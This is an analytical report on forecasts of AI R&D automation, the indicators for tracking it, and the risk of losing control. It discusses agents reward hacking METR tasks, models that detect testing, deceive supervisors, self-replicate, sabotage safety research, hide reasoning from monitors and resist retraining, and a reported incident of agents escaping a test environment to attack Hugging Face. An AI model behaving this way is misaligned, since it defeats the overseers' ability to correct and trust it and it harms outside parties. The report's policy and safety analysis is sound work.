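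Kapoor and Narayanan, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, changed their views less. On 10 November, the day the AI Futures Project published its new dates, they and Bommasani announced a research organisation to study the bottlenecks between AI's capabilities and its effects (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*). They still hold that the speed of human and organisational change will limit the transformation of society more than progress in capabilities will, but they also call for evidence on whether AI can recursively improve itself.

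They have some grounds for keeping their view, since their thesis is mainly about what happens outside companies like the one where METR measured the speed of research. They had also written beforehand, in their 2025 guide, that their whole thesis might be wrong and that this was more likely if recursive self-improvement was achieved. In July, Narayanan repeated in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) that the framework holds unless some discontinuity of that kind occurs.

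They have not given a threshold. The AI Futures Project says it also expects growth to be continuous, but to become extremely fast. If acceleration rises smoothly from 1.7 to 3 to 10 times, it is unclear when Narayanan should conclude that the exception applies.

The forecasts of November 2026 come close to what Carlini was looking for. The *AI 2027* team now expects a superhuman researcher in 2027, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor had said that the world of 2027 would look much like that of 2025. Both could be right if the new AI stayed inside the companies for a while. It will be much harder for both to be right by late 2028, when the *AI 2027* team expects AI to beat top experts at almost everything. A deliberate slowdown would leave the disagreement unresolved.

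### What policymakers gain and lose without probabilities

Suppose a measure would prevent $50 billion of harm in an intelligence explosion. If it costs $100 million, it is worth the money when the chance of an explosion is above 0.2%. If it costs $10 billion, the chance must be above 20%. CSET's finding that experts consider explosions possible and worth preparing for is enough to support the $100 million measure. It is almost no help in deciding on the $10 billion measure, because that decision depends on whether most participants would have answered 2% or 60%.

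Probabilities would also have shown how opinion was distributed. They might have shown that a third group shared Toner's expectation of a superhuman plateau, or that most people without strong views did. But a single average would have been worse than no number. If half the participants said 60% and the other half 2%, the average would be 31%, which nobody believed. Any average would also have depended heavily on who was invited.

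Elicited forecasts of AI progress have a mixed record. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored several groups' forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best record at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, and company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. Probabilities collected in July 2025 might therefore have falsely reassured officials.

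Published dates are also easy to misreport. The AI Futures Project complains in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that the *Guardian*, *Inc* and the *Daily Mirror* implied it had been confident that a major milestone would come in 2027. A think tank that advises Congress has reason to fear such headlines, because a missed date could discredit its other work.

These are good reasons for caution, but they don't outweigh the main advantage of numerical forecasts, which is that people can find out when they were wrong. The AI Futures Project knew that METR's estimate was a serious surprise because it had given it less than a 4% chance. Nobody can score the CSET participants this way, so readers cannot learn whose assumptions have held up best.

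CSET could have kept its account of the reasoning and added a few anonymous forecasts, separated by cluster, of whether specific events would happen by a fixed date. For example, it could have asked participants whether AI would be speeding up progress at any leading company by at least half before the end of 2026. Officials who read the report in January would have had a provisional answer by November.

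## What evidence could show which forecast is right?

Participants in the 2025 workshop agreed that evidence about AI R&D automation would be highly valuable, even though both clusters could explain some of it away. They listed and ranked possible *indicators*, measurable signs of how far automation has gone or how it is affecting progress. Toner and colleagues published 14 of them in three groups and called the list incomplete.

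### Early warning or real use

The *broad capabilities* family covers abilities that AI would probably need before it could automate most research: completing tasks that take people months, coping with messy tasks, and picking up new facts and skills as it works. AI systems in 2025 could use what was in their training data or what a user supplied for a task, but they did not build up skill from one job to the next as a new employee would.

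*Research benchmarks* are standard tests of the tasks that make up AI research. Like measures of broad capability, they can give early warning, because a model can usually do a task before a company reorganises its work around that ability. But the tests miss much of what makes real work hard. OpenAI's GDPval, for example, covers hundreds of tasks from 44 occupations but gives the model one attempt at each, so it can't show whether the model would improve its work over several drafts.

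Evidence from inside AI companies reflects real use, but it arrives late, because a company can delegate a task only once a model can do it. It is also often a trade secret.

| Family | Indicator | Especially valuable | Especially easy to collect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad capabilities | Completing long tasks | Yes | Yes |
| Broad capabilities | Completing messy tasks | Yes | |
| Broad capabilities | Learning new facts and skills on the fly | Yes | |
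| Research benchmarks | Software and hardware engineering | | Yes |
| Research benchmarks | Conducting experiments | | Yes |
| Research benchmarks | Ideation | | |
| Research benchmarks | Strategy and leadership | | |
| Inside companies | Division of R&D spending | | |
| Inside companies | Hiring and layoffs | | |
| Inside companies | Size and sophistication of tasks delegated to AI | Yes | |
| Inside companies | Kinds of tasks that AI R&D involves | | |
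| Inside companies | Gap between internal and public models | | Yes |
| Inside companies | Speed of AI R&D progress | Yes | Yes |
| Inside companies | Researchers' impressions | Yes | Yes |

Toner and colleagues cite METR's first trial as a warning about relying on researchers' impressions, because the programmers in it were wrong about whether AI had sped them up. Researchers' impressions still get marks because Toner and colleagues think these accounts can show which work needs people.

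Measuring the speed of progress is more objective. Some companies track how much computing power they need to reach a fixed *training loss*, a measure of a model's errors during training. If that amount falls faster than it used to, research has probably sped up, although the measurement doesn't show whether AI was the cause.

How a company allocates computing power and hires staff could also show what it expects from AI. If it gives a growing share of its computing power to AI-designed experiments, its managers presumably trust AI's *research taste*, the ability to judge which ideas are worth pursuing. If it lays off junior engineers and hires scientists, it may expect to automate engineering soon. But AI could also take over research so quickly that it sidelines researchers before the company changes its hiring.

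The indicator for the kinds of tasks involved in AI R&D received neither mark, although it bears more directly on the rival forecasts than most of the others on the list. The expanding pie model is holding up if researchers keep having to take on new tasks that AI cannot do. If people's list of tasks only gets shorter, that model is failing, and the remaining question is whether progress will explode or fizzle.

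### The ladder of research tasks

Toner and colleagues arrange the research benchmarks as a ladder. The higher rungs involve longer tasks, more information and work that people need more experience to do.

| Rung, from the top | Typical tasks | Benchmarks CSET knew of |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy and leadership | Setting a direction, choosing priorities, coordinating research | None |
| Ideation | Proposing experiments, identifying what to learn from them | None |
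| Conducting experiments | Implementing them, gathering and analysing data | A few, such as CORE-Bench |
| Software and hardware engineering | Coding, debugging, managing computing clusters, designing chips | Several, such as SWE-bench |

SWE-bench tests whether a model can fix problems that users reported in software projects. CORE-Bench has 270 tasks in which a model tries to reproduce the results of 90 scientific papers.

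The tasks on the top rungs matter most because full automation is impossible until they are automated. While people still do these tasks, the time they take also limits how fast research can go, by Amdahl's law. Yet Toner and colleagues warn that there may be little sign of progress on these tasks until shortly before full automation.

They suggest instead watching how quickly AI masters each successive stage of research. If models took four years to master engineering and two more to master experiments, a forecaster might expect them to master ideation a year or so later. This assumes that ideation is a harder version of the same kind of work. A sceptic who thinks it is different in kind would expect progress to stop before ideation.

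CSET knew of no benchmarks for ideation or strategy, partly because realistic ones are expensive to build. A model being tested would need the programs, datasets and records of past experiments that a real research team has. Copying a real team's is the most practical way to provide them, but companies keep theirs private, and public ones may be in the model's training data, so it could reproduce the answers. Grading is also difficult, because experts may disagree about a research plan, and its results may take months to appear.

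Researchers have since begun to fill the gap. Owen and Bye's 2026 test measured ideation by having models try to match a training technique that people had invented. The models did poorly, which suggests they were still far from mastering this skill.

### GovAI's 14 metrics

In March 2026, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) proposed a more detailed list, with 14 metrics, in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026). The paper rates how feasible each metric is and how sensitive the information would be. Helen Toner took part in a preliminary workshop and survey that informed the paper.

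| Metric | Feasibility | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| AI performance on research tests | High | Low |
| Comparison of AI, people and mixed teams | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| Tests of whether oversight catches sabotage | Low to moderate | Low to moderate |
| Misalignment tests | High | Low to moderate |
| Gains in computing efficiency | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
| Staff views on AI use and productivity | High | Low |
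| AI's role in high-stakes decisions | Low to moderate | High |
| How researchers spend their time | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| Defects in AI's work, by level of review | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| Incidents of AI subverting research | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| Number and performance of researchers | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |
| Division of computing power | Moderate to high | High |
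| Capital share of R&D spending | High | Moderate |
| What AI may do without approval | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |

Several of these metrics turn CSET's broad suggestions into something a company could calculate. CSET had suggested looking at how companies divide their spending, for example, and GovAI's *capital share* is

capital share = (cost of computing power for R&D ÷ total R&D spending) × 100

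A company that spends $6 billion of a $10 billion research budget on computing power has a capital share of 60%. The share should rise if AI takes over work from staff, but it would also rise if chips became more expensive. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend combining the capital share with a breakdown of how the company uses its computing power. If more of that power goes to AI agents inside the company, automation is the more likely explanation.

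The paper also covers oversight, which CSET's list barely mentions. Its *oversight gap* is the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. One way to track the gap is to record how often AI-written code or analysis has defects and how closely people reviewed it. If the amount of review stays the same and defects become more common, the research probably needs more oversight than before.

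Many of the metrics are lagging indicators, and they could miss the most important change. If AI takes over the last 5% of the work, human work no longer limits the speed of research as Amdahl's law describes, but the measured share of automated work rises by only five percentage points. Headcount could also be misleading. People may become more valuable while AI still depends on them, so a company might hire more researchers right up to full automation.

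GovAI proposed the metrics but collected no data on them, so the paper favours neither forecast. Its ratings show why good evidence is scarce. Companies already publish the two metrics rated least sensitive, test scores and staff opinions. The two rated most sensitive, AI's role in major decisions and the division of computing power, would reveal much more about how far automation has gone.

### METR's time horizon

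Completing long tasks is the only broad capability that CSET marked as both valuable and easy to collect, because METR already measured it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to complete tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs each AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. If *t* is the time a task takes a person, the agent's chance of success is roughly

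p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here *h* is the 50% time horizon, the task length *t* at which the chance of success is 50%. β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR put the horizon of the best public models in early 2026 at about 12 hours for 50% success but about an hour and a half for 80%. Those two figures make β about 0.67. If the success curve kept that shape, the models would reach 95% reliability only on tasks of about nine minutes. METR has too few very short tasks to check the nine-minute figure, but the calculation shows why a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean a company can leave an agent alone for 12 hours.

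The tasks are also more neatly defined than most real work. Each comes with everything the agent needs and a clear test of success. The people METR times have no background in the project, so a two-hour task is closer to what a new hire could do in two hours than to what someone who knows the project well could do.

In 2026, the test began to get too easy for AI models. METR (2026) expanded its suite to 228 tasks in January, but only 31 took people eight hours or more, and few were still too hard for the newest models. That month Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. She revisited the forecast in March, after METR had estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, up from about five hours for a model released two and a half months earlier. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities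 (again)* that the confidence interval for the 12-hour estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR later warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with these tasks.

According to Metavert, METR's reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs that had scored as successes on tasks of more than eight hours. They rejected them because the agents had used flaws in the test to get a good score without doing the task properly, which is called *reward hacking*.

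Two outside analyses suggest that the trend is more reliable than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. METR may also have given its hardest tasks to its best people, whose faster times would make those tasks look easier than they are. This possible bias has not been tested, and it could change the doubling time as well.

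Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes hardly differ in difficulty for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases, and some early progress looked more impressive than it was. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises fairly steadily with each doubling of task length, so the finding does little to undermine the recent trend.

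In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues published an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an article in MIT Technology Review, describes the result as continued exponential improvement in some capabilities. This favours the forecast of rapid progress over that of an early plateau for engineering and well-defined experiments, the two lower rungs of CSET's ladder.

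The update reported weaker results on tasks that require judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Toner and colleagues count designing evaluations as a research scientist's task, so this is evidence about whether AI can do higher-level research work. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and told MIT Technology Review that the models' weakness on open-ended tasks did not surprise him.

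These results fit the slow forecast, but they don't count strongly against the fast one. People who expect rapid progress think AI will soon acquire good research judgement, and they don't claim it already has it. Only repeated tests can show whether AI is acquiring that judgement.

### Two tests of research judgement

There are repeated results for one test of judgement. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to pick the better AI safety research proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. Choosing between proposals is a small part of strategy and leadership, since a research leader must also find the options and decide when to abandon one.

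A model that guessed would score 50% on average, and with 92 pairs it would score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of attempts. The best model's result is at the edge of this range, and the human estimate is far outside it.

In November, Wang (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* that two newer models had scored near chance and a third below it. The fast forecast implies that research judgement should improve as models do, and these results showed no sign of improvement. The test has too few pairs to show that models are getting worse. Of the public tests, this one gives the clearest support to the slow forecast, although three months is a short time to look for a trend.

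The support is weaker if the experts' labels are poor guides to which research succeeds. Chan and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Wen and colleagues in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, and in some cases beat human experts. That experiment compared predictions with measured results, whereas *TASTE* compares a model's judgements with an expert's. AI may be better at predicting benchmark results than at recognising what experts value in a proposal, or the experts may be wrong about some proposals.

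Epoch AI tested six models on its own research work, which is closer to CSET's messy tasks than most benchmarks are, and graded the results by hand. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that no model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% of that standard and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. Two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analysing a data centre.

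The models' weaknesses on research tasks were mostly in generating ideas and interpreting results. They reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. This preference would be a serious weakness in an automated research team, because the AI may discard a better idea and build on a worse one.

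Epoch AI's results support the slow forecast's description of current models, since even the best model fell short of an ordinary employee. Epoch AI would have to repeat the test to show how fast models are closing the gap. The results also cast doubt on evidence from benchmarks. Fable 5.2 and Astra have roughly the same score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, but were 17 points apart on real work. A rise in the index may therefore lead to much more useful research from one model than from another.

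### What outsiders cannot see

That weakness matters for the best public estimate of the speed of AI R&D, which covers an indicator CSET marked as both valuable and easy to collect. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relies publicly on the company's own version of the index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. METR suggests the figures may differ because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

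Either figure supports the fast forecast, because research has sped up while people are still involved. Neither shows that the acceleration will continue. To judge that, outsiders would need to know whether bottlenecks are starting to appear.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR as saying that Anthropic shared data on training methods and computing power, test scores for unreleased models, analyses of how much AI speeds up research, and forecasts for a future model. METR found no bottleneck or sharply diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. If that is right, it is among the strongest evidence for the fast forecast. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't tell which ones METR considered or how it ruled them out.

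The gap between internal and public models has been more informative than CSET's marks suggest. Mowshowitz concedes that scores for public models alone could support the view that progress jumped once in 2026 and then returned to its old pace, but he thinks the scores of unreleased models rule this out. Metavert reports an earlier measurement of the gap, from February and March 2026, in which METR judged that companies' internal models probably had an 80% time horizon of three to four hours, at least twice that of the best public models. Outsiders have no regular way to find out how large the gap is now.

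Even when a company publishes an indicator, it may leave out some of the uncertainty. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) compares this with the private version of the same report, in which Anthropic put the central estimate just below two and called a higher true figure plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

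Of the indicators CSET marked as especially valuable, outsiders have the hardest time tracking the size and sophistication of the tasks delegated to AI. Google DeepMind's figure for how many code changes need human help covers part of this, but gives little indication of how difficult the changes were. Outsiders also lack regular figures on how much computing power companies give to experiments designed by AI, and on what new work researchers have had to take on as AI took over their old tasks.

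Publishing all this might still leave both forecasts plausible. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very uncertain about what to conclude from it overall.

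## How far did the reports engage with intelligence explosions and loss of control?

The 2023 roundtable discussed several abilities that could help an AI system escape human control, but CSET's summaries do not describe how this might happen. By 2026, CSET was urging policymakers to prepare for an intelligence explosion. Toner and colleagues explained how automation could leave people with less understanding of AI research and less time to respond to its results, but wrote much less about how people might then lose control.

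### Loss of control in 2023

Three of the abilities on CSET's 2023 list could together lead to a loss of control. A model that recognises when developers are testing it could behave well until it is deployed. It could then deceive its supervisors, copy itself to computers they don't know about, and keep running after they shut down the original.

CSET lists situational awareness, deception and replication separately, as abilities for companies to test for. Neither its two summaries nor the passages Google DeepMind quotes from the full report connect them in this way. The summaries also don't explain why a model would behave like this. A criminal might instruct it to, or it might have picked up unwanted goals in training, but the summaries never mention misaligned goals. In their introduction, Toner and colleagues name bioweapons and cybersecurity as areas where AI could pose new risks.

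Participants came closest to the subject when they discussed what Google DeepMind describes as replication "without human oversight". CSET recommended crisis plans for AI accidents, which could cover an escaped model, though its summary gives no example of an accident. PNNL added that nobody yet knows how to patch AI systems the way companies patch ordinary software. That would make a misbehaving model harder to correct.

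Other people were already discussing loss of control openly. In a paper published the same month as the roundtable, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) gave "evading human control" as an example of a dangerous capability. Jess Whittlestone, one of the co-authors, took part in the roundtable. In October, the UK government published a paper on frontier AI that described two ways to lose control: people might hand over more and more decisions to AI, or AI systems might seek influence for themselves. Loss of control had its own session at an international summit in November, according to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023 roundtable chairs' summaries* (2023). CSET's silence therefore probably reflects the roundtable's focus on the next few years rather than ignorance of the idea.

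### Strategic surprise

*Strategic surprise* is a large shift in capability or power that governments are unprepared for because they did not foresee it. A classic example is the Soviet Union's launch of the Sputnik satellite in 1957. *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise* (Langan Riekhof and Lin, 2026) discusses the concept in connection with several technologies, including AI, bioengineering and quantum technology.

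Toner and colleagues made strategic surprise the first takeaway of their report. They describe a scenario in which AI research accelerates enormously in secret inside a company. In it, outsiders notice little until the resulting systems start to operate outside the company and their impact is "suddenly very large".

This scenario requires rapid acceleration and a company that keeps its best systems to itself. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, asked 25 AI researchers whether companies would withhold such systems. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, ten expected companies to keep models that could meaningfully speed up AI research for internal use, four expected a public release, and six thought it would depend on the company or the circumstances. The abstract gives a higher figure, 17 of 25, perhaps because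 it counts some of the conditional answers.

The most common reason for expecting secrecy was competition, since a company that sold such a model would help its rivals. Another was a shortage of chips, because a company can't use the same computing power to serve customers and do research. One researcher suggested that $100,000 of computing power might do work worth $1 million in researchers' salaries.

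Companies also face pressures against secrecy. They have to show investors growing revenue, employees leak information or change jobs, and a government might step in. Companies might therefore sell weaker versions of their best models and keep the full versions for themselves. Outsiders would then see steady progress and could badly underestimate what the companies had.

A partial surprise of this kind seems more likely than a completely hidden intelligence explosion. By November 2026, METR had publicly estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, so officials almost certainly knew that research was accelerating. They could still be wrong about how fast, because Anthropic had redacted much of the evidence.

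### Less understanding of the research

Toner and colleagues describe two ways that automating AI research could increase risks to society, both taken from *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025). They say that the workshop's discussions affirmed both.

The first is that people would understand and oversee less of the research. Researchers already have trouble fully understanding what today's systems produce, though in principle they could check everything AI contributes. As AI does more of the work, less of it will be easy for people to follow. Faster research also leaves less time for review, and a company that pauses to review its work risks falling behind its competitors. With fewer people closely involved, the company is less likely to notice that a system is harmful, work out why and fix it.

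*Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) estimates how much AI output there would be to check. If 10,000 AI researchers each produced 1,000 tokens a second, they would together produce about 10¹² tokens a day. A thousand people reading 250 words a minute for 40 hours a week would get through about 10⁸ words a day. The AI researchers would therefore write roughly 10,000 times as much as the people could read. If the number of AI researchers grew about 3.3-fold a year, as the world's computing power has since 2022, the ratio would reach about a million after four years.

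These figures overstate the problem in one respect, because the head of a large laboratory doesn't read everything the staff write either, and relies on summaries from people who have earned some trust. With 10,000 AI researchers, other AI systems would have to write most of the summaries. Oversight would then depend on whether those systems were trustworthy, which is something alignment research is supposed to establish.

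Lermen expects alignment research to fall behind because it is harder to automate. An AI researcher can measure whether a model has become better at programming, but scoring whether a model is honest or would accept correction is much harder. The success of Anthropic's automated alignment researchers is partial evidence against this, but they worked on failures that people already knew how to measure, and Lermen is mainly concerned about failures that people can't yet measure.

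People also tend to check less carefully after a system has been right a few times. Some monitoring methods rely on reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Lermen points out that an automated researcher looking for efficiency might switch to a way of reasoning that people cannot read, and so disable the monitoring without intending any harm.

### Less time to respond

The second danger is that AI would improve too quickly for people to notice new abilities, understand them and act. Toner and colleagues include researchers and executives among these people, as well as policymakers and the public.

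Suppose it takes six months to develop a safeguard against a new ability. At the current pace, AI makes six months' worth of progress in that time. If research were ten times as fast, AI would make the progress that now takes five years, and the safeguard might be useless against the latest systems.

Faster research would also widen the gap between the best models inside companies and the best public ones, even if companies released models as promptly as they do now. If a company releases each model three months after it starts using it, and research becomes ten times as fast, the public would be behind by as much progress as now takes two and a half years. Toner and colleagues warn that outsiders would then find it harder to help manage the risks, and that leading companies would gain power over everyone else.

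In the meantime, AI could cause harm without escaping control. Toner and colleagues mention attackers who use AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons, and broader effects on jobs and on people's relationships with AI.

Either problem can occur without the other. If research becomes highly automated but progress fizzles, people may understand little of the research but have plenty of time. If new kinds of human work keep appearing, as in the expanding pie model, people could stay closely involved in research that moves too fast for governments to keep up with. An intelligence explosion would cause both problems at once. So even someone who thinks an explosion is very unlikely has reason to care about oversight.

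Toner and colleagues say both risks grow as more of the research becomes automated. They also expect competition to push developers to automate "as rapidly as they can", even if the developers dislike the consequences. They don't hedge this prediction, although it is about how companies will behave.

### AI that steers the research

The discussion of misaligned AI is much more tentative. Several attendees, "more speculatively," emphasised possible risks from sophisticated systems with unwanted goals. With less human oversight, such systems "could hypothetically" use automated research to pursue those goals.

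The report does not explain how AI systems would do this, but Clymer and colleagues give examples. An AI agent that writes training data for the next model could plant dangerous knowledge or goals in that model. An agent that runs safety experiments could falsify the results. An agent that grades other models could fail to report their bad behaviour.

AI systems were already doing some of this work in 2025, so misaligned ones would have had the opportunity to interfere. The speculative part was whether AI systems would develop lasting goals of their own and be capable enough to pursue them undetected. Toner and colleagues cite research on sabotage by AI and on how narrow training can make a model broadly misaligned. That research made the risk credible, but it was reasonable at the time to call the risk speculative.

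Toner and colleagues describe the worst outcome by quoting a 2024 article in *Science*, in which leading AI researchers warned of "an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems" that could end in human extinction. They attribute the warning to "some leaders in the field" and add that there is little consensus about the effects of extremely advanced AI. Workshop participants also disagreed about how high such scenarios should rank among the dangers of AI.

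The report barely describes what could happen between weaker oversight and possible extinction. Lermen calls this missing stage an *unrecoverable alignment failure*. A company that finds a serious fault in a model today can expect to go back to an earlier version, retrain the model or pause its use. A misaligned system far more capable than people might hide the fault, resist retraining and prevent its own replacement. The company would then have lost control even though its staff knew what was wrong.

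### What the report leaves out

Toner and colleagues give no probabilities and do not name a level of automation at which a company should slow down or stop. They note that several companies' safety frameworks use automated AI R&D as a trigger for stricter precautions, but they call these frameworks nascent and do not propose a trigger of their own. They also do not discuss technical ways to supervise automated researchers or catch sabotage. They concede in their last sentence that further work is needed to find policies "sufficient to manage the potentially extreme risks" of rapid acceleration.

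Clymer and colleagues had tried to fill some of these gaps three months before CSET's workshop. Their paper came out of a two-day meeting, organised by the Safe AI Forum, of 20 experts from academia, industry, civil society and policymaking in several countries. Its authors include researchers at Fudan University, Tsinghua University and Shanghai AI Lab. In 2024, an international group of scientists had called for a ban on AI that improves itself without explicit human approval and assistance, but it was unclear what would count as meaningful approval. The meeting's participants agreed on two thresholds and four precautions that developers should have in place before reaching them.

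| | Threshold One | Threshold Two |
|---|---|---|
| What AI agents can do | Automate most of a company's research and engineering | Improve rapidly to catastrophic capabilities with little computing power and little human help |
| Main dangers | Sabotage of safety work; unauthorised use of the company's computers | Safety measures and governments fall behind; dangerous AI spreads through theft or escape |
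| Precautions | Understand the safety-critical details of how AI is trained and tested; detect agents that seriously misuse computing power | Quickly tell the home government about catastrophic risks; prevent people or AI systems from stealing critical software |

A company reaches Threshold One when giving up AI agents would reduce its productivity more than laying off half of its software engineers and researchers. This definition is unusually concrete and can be roughly checked against recent estimates. The AI Futures Project calculated from METR's figures that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.7. Giving up AI would then slow progress by about 41%. Laying off half the researchers would slow it by 50% if progress depended only on staff, but by less if computing power also matters. Anthropic may therefore be close to Threshold One or already past it, though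 METR's wide range makes this quite uncertain.

The second threshold is much higher. AI agents would have to reach catastrophic capabilities quickly, for example within a year, helped by at most a handful of people with ordinary technical skills. "Catastrophic" means able to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people.

The definition of "little" computing power is odd because it includes anything up to 100 times what leading developers use for training. Almost no thief could use a model that needed that much, so the definition fits the danger of theft poorly. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that Threshold Two might never be crossed, and they propose no specific way to measure it.

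The paper calls the thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action". It says developers should have the precautions ready in time, but it does not require anyone to stop at either threshold. It is more specific than CSET's report about what could go wrong and how to prevent it, but goes no further than that report in specifying when AI research should halt.

### Why researchers worry about automation

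Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers at frontier companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025, just after CSET's workshop. Twenty identified automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself.

The researchers' reasons resemble the second danger that Toner and colleagues describe more than the speculative one. In 18 interviews, researchers said that automated AI research would make other AI risks worse, and in 17 they feared that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it. Six mentioned concentration of power. Field and colleagues do not list rogue AI among the main concerns, though it could be one of the risks that automation makes worse.

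Many of the researchers were also sceptical about the most extreme scenario. In 16 interviews, they raised technical constraints, such as limited computing power, that might prevent explosive growth. Far more researchers were therefore concerned about automated research than were confident that it would lead to an explosion. This supports CSET's decision to recommend preparation without endorsing the forecast.

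The figure of 20 out of 25 does not describe AI researchers in general. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and about one in seven took part. They found some of them by searching for papers on topics such as "intelligence explosion", and another ten through professional contacts and recommendations. The interviewers also used Anthropic's Claude to classify answers to some questions, including how serious the researchers considered the risk.

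Interviewees' views differed by employer, which CSET's report leaves out. Researchers at frontier companies regularly discussed self-improving AI with colleagues, and most saw a clear path to automated research. Academics were more likely to see major obstacles, and one said raising the subject could get a person "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Company researchers have seen more of the latest systems, but they also have a financial interest in rapid progress, and people who expect it are more likely to join such companies.

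### Was CSET right to be so cautious?

CSET had good reasons to avoid thresholds. Toner and colleagues wanted to bring a little-known debate to a wider audience, and officials who had never heard of an intelligence explosion might have dismissed a report that began with rogue AI. The workshop also included people who doubted the whole scenario, and some of them would probably have refused to sign a report that named a stopping point. The agreement about preparation would then have been less impressive.

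Thresholds are also hard to choose. Field and colleagues' interviewees were split over *red lines*, limits that should trigger a major response from developers or governments. One said that the more concrete a red line is, the less closely it matches the danger. For example, a rule based on a certain programming test is easy to check, but an AI could pass the test without being close to an intelligence explosion. A vaguer rule against "autonomous self-improvement" describes the danger better, but nobody could say exactly when a company had broken it. Some interviewees also feared that a limit set too early would block useful research.

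The argument against this caution is that officials need to know what they are preparing for. Stronger cyber defences help against outside attackers who use AI, but they do little if AI systems corrupt the research that produces their successors. To guard against that, someone has to check the training data and repeat the safety experiments. A reader of the 2026 report would learn that extreme risks are possible but could easily miss the need for these checks.

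Clymer and colleagues' paper shows that a mixed group can agree on more than CSET's did. The comparison is imperfect, because a meeting that set out to limit the dangers of automated research probably attracted fewer people who doubted them. But CSET could have been more specific without asking the doubters to change their minds. Toner and colleagues explained how an intelligence explosion would work, alongside three models in which it would not happen, and nobody had to endorse any of them. They could have described a loss of control in the same way. It was defensible to omit thresholds, but the report would have been more useful with that explanation.

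Toner has been much blunter under her own name. In *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* (Toner, 2026), she writes that leading companies are trying to build machines that can outwit any human, and "do not know if they will be able to steer those machines". The report's milder language therefore probably reflects the need for agreement more than her own views.

### An escape and a safety review

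Toner was responding to the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which began when OpenAI's agents broke out of a supposedly secure test environment. At least one of the models involved had not been released. The public found out because both companies chose to disclose the attack. According to Toner, no frontier AI policy would have required them to tell even a government body.

The incident partly resembles CSET's idea of strategic surprise, because a system inside a company affected the outside world before the public knew it existed. But it did not involve a sudden acceleration in AI research. It also falls short of a full loss of control, since nothing in Toner's account suggests that OpenAI was unable to stop the agents once it knew what they were doing.

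The Hugging Face attack makes misaligned AI look less hypothetical. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' behaviour over six days at OpenAI. Greenblatt had co-written CSET's 2026 report. Soon after the attack, Toner had written that the agents were trying to steal the answers to a test, but the investigators found that their main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored. Either way, the agents were pursuing something their developers did not want, and they did not need a plan to take over AI research to do so. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the attack "a major warning shot" that might be the last.

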